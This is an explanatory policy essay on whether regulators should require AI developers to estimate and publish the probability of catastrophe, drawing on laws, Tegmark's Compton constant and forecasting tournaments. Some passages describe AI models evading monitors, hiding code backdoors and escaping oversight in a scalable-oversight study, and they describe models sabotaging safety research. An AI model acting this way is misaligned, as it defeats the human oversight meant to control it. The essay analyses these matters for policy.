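# Should regulators collect and publish AI developers' own estimates of the probability of catastrophe?

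## What developers would be asked and what they report today

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Some of the people who work there believe these systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, loss of human control over AI, or harm on a similar scale, and several have estimated the probability as a percentage. A self-reported estimate is a probability of catastrophe given by the developer whose work creates the risk. Some people want regulators to collect these estimates and publish them. Others object that the estimates have no sound basis, that developers will shade them out of self-interest, or that publishing them will mislead people. Governments have started to require risk assessments from AI developers, but as of December 2026 no law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to state the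 probability of catastrophe as a percentage.

### A "very low" rating and a ten per cent figure

Two statements that came out of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2026 show why the wording of such a request matters so much. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, contains ratings for four dangers:

- sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it: "very low but not negligible";
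- automated research that speeds up technology fast enough to upset the balance of power, or that an AI with dangerous goals turns to its own ends: "very low";
- help for individuals or small groups who want chemical or biological weapons of known kinds: "very low but not negligible";
- help for better-resourced groups who want novel weapons of that sort: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

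These are verbal risk ratings, levels in words with no number attached.

Seven months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes his estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade."

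Hubinger's view mostly doesn't conflict with what Anthropic has told the public. In the same post he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the radio station Gaydio reported. His worry was superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which he thinks could arise once AI systems start building smarter versions of themselves. Nairobi Law Monthly reported the same distinction. He therefore seems to have agreed with his employer on the question Anthropic had answered in February.

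The February ratings are based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and on what people were using it for. Hubinger's figure covers AI from any developer over ten years, including systems not yet built, so a person can hold both views without contradiction.

The separation isn't complete, though. Anthropic counts sabotage as a present danger partly because a model that quietly undermines safety research now could make a catastrophe more likely later. The company prioritizes sabotage that would greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. But the size of that increase depends on the starting probability, which the executive summary doesn't give. An increase of half adds 5 percentage points to a probability of 10%, but only 0.05 points to a probability of 0.1%. A reader who shares Hubinger's view of the decade and a reader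 who finds the whole subject far-fetched can therefore both accept "very low but not negligible" while having quite different amounts of danger in mind.

### What a request has to settle

Hubinger's ten per cent is a subjective probability: a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 100%. Nobody has counted past civilisations that built superintelligence and worked out what share of them died. One way to give the figure a meaning is by comparison. Someone who puts an event at 10% is as confident that it will happen as that a blind draw from a bag of 100 balls, ten of them red, will produce a red one. Two well-informed people can hold different subjective probabilities without either of them having made an error in arithmetic. (And ">10%" is only a floor. It fits a belief of 11% and a belief of 60%.)

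The usual check on people who state such probabilities is calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Measuring calibration takes a long record, but a forecast about human extinction produces one outcome at most, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast. A regulator can't fix this by drafting its questions carefully, but careful drafting can make sure that two developers who give different numbers really disagree.

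Published estimates of catastrophe refer to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) contains several of the best-known figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, puts the probability of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These figures don't show whether Amodei is more pessimistic than Hinton, because things could go very badly with most people still alive. Legal definitions set a much lower threshold. Under California's SB 53, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people is large enough to count. Anthropic, in its February report, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and explains in a footnote that it deals with statutory definitions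 in separate documents. A developer could therefore truthfully give very different probabilities of "catastrophe" under the two definitions.

The time span also matters because the risk may not be spread evenly over time. If a 10% risk over a decade were spread evenly, the chance *q* in any one year would satisfy (1 − *q*)^10 = 0.9, which makes *q* about 1.05% and the chance in any one quarter about 0.26%. But Hubinger puts little of the risk on present models and presumably most of it on future systems. If a regulator asked him every three months about the next three months, his estimates might stay small until the quarter in which the danger arrived. A longer horizon avoids this problem but requires people to estimate the risk from systems that don't exist yet.

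A developer's answer could cover a single model, everything the company runs (Anthropic's February assessment includes models that it uses only internally), or the whole industry. Anthropic also separates marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk that other developers already impose, from absolute risk, which is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe over the decade is 10%, that it would fall to 9.5% if one careful company shut down, and that it would fall to 4% if every company copied the careful one. The careful company's marginal risk is then half a percentage point, and its absolute risk is 4%. Most citizens would presumably want to know the 10% instead, because it is the risk from the industry as it actually is, careless firms included. Hubinger was estimating this industry-wide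 risk.

Marginal risk figures also needn't add up to the total risk. Suppose five companies each have a model that could guide a terrorist through making the same pathogen. Withdrawing any one model would change almost nothing, because the terrorist could use one of the others. All five companies could correctly report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the terrorist could make the pathogen with any of their models.

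An estimate also depends on the safeguards the estimator assumes. Anthropic's overall ratings take account of its protections, which for weapons include automatic filters on dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model. If the filters fail or someone steals the model, the rating no longer applies. A ten-year estimate depends much more on such assumptions. Hubinger also wrote, in the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Any estimate for the decade therefore includes guesses about whether somebody will find one and what governments will do in the meantime. An official considering a new rule would find it more useful to have two estimates, one with the rule and one without it.

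Last, somebody has to give the answer. Hubinger wrote "I personally think". A company doesn't hold a degree of belief in the way that a person does; it issues a document that several people have approved, and they may not agree with one another. Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is the accusation of one departing employee, and it proves little about how any particular document came about. Still, a regulator has to choose. A company's official figure is one for which the company can answer. Figures from named individuals would reveal how far people inside the firm disagree, provided that they all answer the same question. (Averaging Amodei's 25% with Hubinger's 10% would be meaningless, since the two men were talking about different events.)

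A regulator could settle all this by asking the chief executive and the head of safety research to state, separately, the probability that AI systems from any developer kill more than a billion people before 1 January 2037, given the safeguards and laws they expect to exist. Each would then state how far that probability would fall if their own company stopped training new models tomorrow. This wording is clumsy and every choice in it is debatable, but if two people gave probabilities of 2% and 20%, they would be disagreeing about the risk rather than interpreting the question differently.

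### Collecting an estimate and publishing it

A regulator can ask for estimates without showing them to anyone, so collecting and publishing are separate decisions. Together they allow four policies:

- The government neither collects estimates nor requires their publication. Developers and their staff speak up or stay quiet as they please.
- Developers must file an estimate, and the regulator keeps it confidential.
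- Developers must file an estimate, and the regulator or the company publishes it.
- Nobody has to produce an estimate, but a company that has already made one for its own purposes must publish it.

Much of the argument over disclosure depends on which of these requirements people have in mind. The fear that a published figure will frighten or mislead the public is not a reason to oppose confidential filing. The complaint that nobody can know the probability of an unprecedented event applies equally to confidential and public filings. Requiring companies to publish only the estimates they already have would give them a good reason never to write one down, even though it looks like the mildest form of compulsion.

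### What the law requires in December 2026

California has the most developed American rules in force. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, those whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;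 or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The definition specifies the size of the harm exactly but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Before or when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require the developer to express any result as a number, so a company that makes a purely qualitative assessment can publish a qualitative summary. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

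When a company uses a model only internally, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. Here too, the company need not give a percentage. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must issue an annual report on safety incidents, with companies' names removed, but this duty covers only past incidents, not the companies' risk assessments. The public therefore sees least about the systems that developers use to build successor systems, which may matter most on Hubinger's account of how the danger could arise.

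New York has largely copied this scheme in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The two states require identical transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As of December 2026, New York's reporting duties have not begun.

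The reporting provisions in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* do not require a number either. The act differs from California's law in what officials can do with a filing. Developers send summaries about internal use to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and they need its agreement for any schedule other than a quarterly one. In California, the developer only has to notify the state of its choice. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies, but not with the public. Its annual report, from 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as well as incident data. That might let it describe in general terms what developers have told it about their risks. The office can also make rules, but whether those could require percentages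 is a legal question that will remain open at least until it writes some.

The European Union comes closer to asking for a probability. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits companies that sign it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, a category that includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. But the estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Two of the Code's three examples are in words: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", and a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. The third pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

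AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents risk modelling and risk estimation together as a major advance on what companies do now. This seems right for modelling, which requires a company to trace the paths by which its model could lead to harm. The advance in estimation is smaller than the word "estimation" suggests. Anthropic already describes risk as "very low", which has the same form as the Code's own example, "moderate", so a company could meet this part of the Code without changing how it expresses risk.

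The Code is more demanding on some of the points that a good request has to settle. Companies must compare the risk from a model with safeguards to the risk from a model whose full capabilities testers have drawn out. They must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. They must also forecast, with reasons, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give this forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This is the closest current regulation comes to an official request for a developer's forecast, but it covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A developer could answer it in full without any view on whether those capabilities will hurt anyone.

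Under the Code, each company sends its full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends an interim report. For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Unless a company chooses to publish more, outsiders cannot tell whether it gave the AI Office a percentage or only described the risk in words.

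The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission could presumably use these powers to press a company to explain what it means by "moderate".

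## The case for requiring and publishing a number

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they release it, rather than describe the risk with a word like "moderate". In May 2025 he told The Guardian (2025) that feeling good about the system isn't enough: "They have to calculate the percentage."

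Tegmark calls this probability the Compton constant. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who supposedly let the first atomic bomb test go ahead only after his colleagues had calculated the odds that it would set the atmosphere on fire. Tegmark thinks that if several companies calculated the constant and reached a consensus, governments would find the "political will" to agree on global safety rules. His own figure is 90%. He is a campaigner as well as a physicist (he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in building powerful AI). But he presents the 90% as the result of a calculation, which others can check.

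### Where the 90% comes from

Tegmark and three of his students made the calculation in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The team wanted a failure rate for it because American regulators already hold airliners and nuclear reactors to numerical limits.

Researchers had 15 language models play four games. Each model played both a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade supervision. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question and a Guard picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hides a flaw in a program and a Guard looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape from a monitor, and another model referees.

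The team turned the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)), so a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They then fitted lines showing how a model's rating in each role rises with its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The lines predict how a Guard would do against a far more capable Houdini.

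A weak Guard can supervise a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for the next one up, and so on, instead of supervising the strongest system directly. This works only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply, and four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give about a 66% chance overall. The team searched for the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success. For a system 400 points of general ability above the first Guard, that chance was 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

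The main text has no 90% estimate for superintelligence. Tegmark's figure probably reflects the three games in which oversight fails about nine times in ten. If he had used Debate, he would have got 48%, which isn't very reassuring either, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

The 400-point gap matters at least as much as the choice of games. According to the online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team tested models that scored between 1103 and 1377 on the Arena scale, a spread of 274 points, so the headline results extrapolate beyond what it observed. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would score. A smaller gap would have produced a milder figure than 90%, while at a gap of around 1,000 points the success rate drops to almost nothing.

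The researchers also instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, so the failure rates apply to an AI that is already trying to evade its supervisors. If someone put the chance that a superintelligence would try at 30% and accepted everything else, they would get 27% instead of 90%. The calculation also leaves out any other safeguards a company might have. The researchers are fairly open about most of this, and list the simplified games and the prompted deception among the limitations. They leave a realistic estimate of the Compton constant to future work, so Tegmark is asking companies for an estimate that his own group doesn't yet know how to make.

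### What Compton accepted

The nuclear precedent is weaker than the name suggests. During the war, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy for the reaction to spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Compton. The famous odds come from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, which says that Compton would have stopped the project if the chances had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was "slightly less".

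The Guardian and Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023) give this figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Tegmark and his students give it as three in 100,000, which is ten times larger. The best-known number in the history of existential risk now circulates in three versions, and the largest is 90 times the smallest.

The figure attributed to Compton may never have existed. The science writer Philip Ball notes in *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, published in Nautilus, that many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought Buck had misunderstood Compton completely. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. Tegmark's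 paper itself calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe may have grown more certain over time, though. According to Time, he had earlier told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan published, suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by the end and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

By 1946 at the latest, Teller and two colleagues had shown that heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. By Wellerstein's reading, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains even at the most dangerous temperature, which was many times hotter than any bomb they had in mind could reach. He adds that they found this margin a bit uncomfortable. Another physicist could check every step of their argument, which contains no probabilities. AI developers have no comparable argument about whether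 a system will try to escape. The episode is therefore a good precedent for making companies show their reasoning, but a rather poor one for making them state odds.

### A statement for companies to adopt

Another version of the proposal would have companies admit the danger frankly instead of calculating its probability. In 2023, people worried about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, drafted a statement for the leading companies to adopt. In it, a company would admit that AGI is very dangerous and could cause human extinction. It would explain that it is building AGI anyway because of its particular situation, and that it wishes it didn't have to. It would also name specific, verifiable developments that would make it consider stopping.

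This draft contains no numbers. A more modest suggestion, made in reply, was a web page where each company gives its views on risk. The sample text for that page includes numbers, all invented for illustration. In it, the company's leaders put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10%, and the chance of their own company's AI doing so within five years at around 3%. The sample also gives separate figures for an AI taking over a large part of the world and for an AI helping terrorists kill more than a billion people.

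The sample page names a death toll and separates the company from the industry, both points on which a request can go wrong. Its 10% has no time limit, which is a real gap. An optimistic company could comply by publishing a tiny number, and its critics would then at least know what they were disagreeing with. But the page omits what would change the company's mind, which the original statement includes, so a reader who learns that a company puts the risk at 10% still doesn't know whether it would stop at 20%.

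### Whether people are owed the size of the risk

Most supporters of disclosure start from the principle that it is wrong to gamble with people's lives without telling them the odds. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint than the driver, because he is risking billions of lives and has asked almost none of those people for their consent.

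Whether a risk is acceptable depends on its size, and people set different limits. Häggström wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10^−30, because crossing the street is more dangerous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his own limit, except to say that it is far above 10^−30 and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. Neither of them can apply his limit without some idea of the actual risk, and "very low" is too vague to compare with either limit.

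Häggström acknowledges that the analogy with medical consent has limits. Informed consent in the medical sense would let every affected person refuse, and then no large project would ever go ahead. He settles for democratic consent, which would need elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The need for informed voters is an argument for publishing estimates and not just filing them with a regulator.

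The passenger in the taxi knows the risk is 1%, but Häggström concedes that nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe from releasing a new AI model. A developer's estimate might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Publishing it would tell people only what some executives think, but that is still worth something. A driver who privately believed that the jump had a 1% chance of killing his passengers, and told them it would be fine, would wrong them even if his belief turned out to be mistaken. The consent argument is therefore a good reason to make companies reveal beliefs they already hold. It is a weaker reason to make a company invent a figure when nobody there has one, and no reason to call the result "the risk".

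### What "very low" leaves out

A term such as "very low" can cover both 0.01% and 1%, and the difference matters a great deal when the risk is taken repeatedly. Critics complained of this vagueness in a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* includes a formula for repeated risks. Suppose that companies take the same risk once a year, with a probability *p* each time of losing control for good. The chance of still being in control after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to one half when *n* = ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*). At 1% a year that takes 69 years, less than a lifetime in many countries. At 0.01% it takes about 6,900 years. Häggström similarly argues that if each new model carried Aaronson's 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

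Readers also disagree about what such words mean. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described in a 1964 essay how he and his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked those same colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed members of the public in 24 countries sentences from reports by the UN's climate science panel and asked what probability phrases such as "very unlikely" conveyed. The panel defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 10% or less. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they moved closer to the official meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range beside the phrase. Climate phrases aren't AI risk ratings, and a category that covers 0 to 10% can't separate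 0.01% from 1%. Still, a company that describes a risk as "very low" has little control over the probability readers infer.

A company that really can't tell 0.01% from 1% would overstate its knowledge by publishing a figure of 0.3%, so a sceptic can defend vague wording as honest. The story of Compton's odds also shows how quickly a number can lose its caveats and decimal places. These are strong reasons not to demand a single figure, but weaker reasons to prefer words, because the company could admit its uncertainty and show how large it is by writing "somewhere between 0.01% and 1%". Some companies might have to give a range so wide that it rules out almost nothing, but a legislator would probably want to know that too.

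### Comparing companies and years

Numbers can be compared. If five companies answered the same question every January, anyone could see which gave the highest estimate and whether the estimates were rising. Answers to different questions can't establish a trend, even when they come from the same person. Tegmark's paper attributes to Dario Amodei a 2023 estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of losing control of superintelligence. Amodei's more recent estimate of 25% was for things going very badly in general, so the two figures don't show whether he has become more pessimistic.

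Fixed wording would solve that problem, but companies' estimates may also differ because of temperament, which is harder to correct for. An anxious company with excellent safeguards could report 10% while a careless one reported 0.1%, and a reader who treated the estimates as a safety ranking would think the careless company was safer. Changes in one company's estimate are easier to interpret, at least while the same people are answering. If a safety team's estimate rises from 3% to 8% in a year, something has probably happened, and an official can ask what. These trends may well be the most useful information a reporting scheme could produce.

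Comparison also creates a risk for the first company to publish. Suppose OpenAI published an estimate of a 10% chance that its AI would kill a billion people, while Meta went on treating the subject as fearmongering. OpenAI might lose customers and draw more scrutiny from regulators, even though Meta's systems were no safer. Amodei has given frightening figures in public without obvious damage to Anthropic's business, so the fear may be exaggerated. Companies could agree to publish on the same day, but that coordination might raise antitrust problems. A legal duty on all of them would remove both difficulties. This argument for compulsion seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because it holds even if every company is willing to be frank.

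### Holding a company to its number

Requiring a number would also make it easier to catch people who say one thing at work and another to the public, as Jacob Coxon accused senior staff at Anthropic of doing. A description like "very low" is hard to prove false. But if a company told a regulator 0.1% and its internal messages showed leaders discussing 10% for the same event over the same period, investigators could question it about a specific contradiction. California already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban would be easier to apply to a number.

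A company's lawyers would expect its filed estimate to be compared with internal ones. They could advise staff not to write estimates down, and then file whatever figure was easiest to defend. Even a stark contradiction, such as an internal estimate of 10% and a filed one of 0.1%, might prove little, since the leadership could reply that the first was one person's guess and the second was the considered view. Asking named executives to sign their own estimates would make that reply harder to give, but it would also pressure them to agree on a number they could all accept.

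## The case against using such numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, because those estimates are guesses. Their objection applies to anyone's estimate, not only a developer's. A company's estimate could still be a guess even if the company defined every term, believed the figure and had its chief executive sign it.

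### Three ways to reach a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think a forecaster can answer a sceptic only by citing past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to forecast. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, though a forecaster could at least look at other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal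 species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say these reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's farming. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no comparable theory covers either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate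 wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

That leaves judgement. A forecaster with an excellent record may deserve trust without giving reasons, but a record of calling elections says little about an event so unlike an election. (Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that no realistic record would expose a forecaster who habitually overstated tiny probabilities.)

This argument seems right about superintelligence but is less convincing about a company's next model, which the company has tested and outsiders mostly haven't. The company's estimate of whether that model could help someone make a known pathogen may rest on real evidence, while its estimate of the probability of catastrophe over the next thirty years mostly can't.

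### What a government owes the people it restricts

Governments routinely act on poor evidence, so the weakness of the estimates is not enough to rule out using them in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor add the political premise that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If an official stops companies from releasing models that anyone can download, the people who would have used those models are entitled to a reason. An expert estimate of 10% is a weak reason unless the experts can explain the figure.

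The two authors ask for less justification when a policy is less burdensome. This seems sensible, but it weakens their argument as an objection to disclosure, because making a company write down an estimate hardly restricts it. They don't want forecasters to stop publishing, only to explain their methods and evidence clearly, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. Their position is mostly compatible with a law requiring developers to publish an estimate and the reasoning behind it, but not with one banning any model with an estimated risk above 1%.

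The premise is also open to dispute. A developer too acts on a controversial belief, that the risk is small enough to take, and the people who would die if it were wrong can reasonably reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the freedom to build as the default, so anyone who wants to restrict it must prove the danger. For Häggström, whose taxi passenger never agreed to the jump, the default is freedom from other people's gambles, and the builder must prove safety. Laws use both defaults. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while most software goes on sale without anybody's permission. Which default suits AI can't be settled by forecasting, but the choice largely determines who suffers when the estimates are poor.

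### The tournament of 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, as evidence that judgements vary wildly. Its 169 participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats, or "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting short-term events. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid for persuasive written arguments and, because forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked, for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

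The extinction question asked whether AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave this a 3% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to the results Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute. Individual estimates differed far more than the medians did. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1%, and another quarter gave figures too small to see on the institute's chart. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found hardly any quantitative models. One argument was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

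Four months of discussion in the tournament barely changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the questions were too distant for their forecasts to be proved wrong any time soon. The format may also have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants complained of hasty notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took a week. About half the experts dropped out. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that these people disagreed, but weaker evidence that no argument could have brought them closer.

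The superforecasters and experts disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6% (these baselines differ from the main results because not everyone answered). The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

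### What has moved since

The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the superforecasters did badly on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that actually happened on four AI tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

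Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who took the tournament's numbers seriously to prefer the superforecasters', because specialists tend to forecast worse. That advice now looks doubtful for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had been the most wrong about the previous 18 months, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. This counts against dismissing whatever developers predict as hype. But predicting AI's capabilities is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill people, and the two seemed unrelated in the tournament, where participants who did better on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run. A regulator still can't use track records to choose between the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, so on this point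 the later results support the 2024 essay.

The institute has also collected new estimates from a standing panel of experts in May and June 2026 and from four leading AI models that September. The table shows median estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
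| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures probably differ because the institute asked different people. If the two groups of experts were comparable, the figures would mean that experts had become less worried during four years in which AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If surveying different experts can halve the median, the figure a regulator receives depends heavily on who was surveyed.

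AI models don't solve this problem. Their forecasts for 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but human extinction is a highly unusual one, and, as Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers still have to learn how that success declines on unusual questions.

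The estimates vary partly because they define catastrophe differently, as Hinton's and Amodei's figures did. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But it counted outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

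### Whether the estimates run high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high as well as unreliable. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that may easily believe it can end the world. Among those who work on AI safety, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. Worried people may also be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring systems also encourage higher estimates, because the penalty is unlimited for giving zero to something that then happens, but tiny for giving 1% to something that almost never does. Published medians may then anchor the next round of forecasts.

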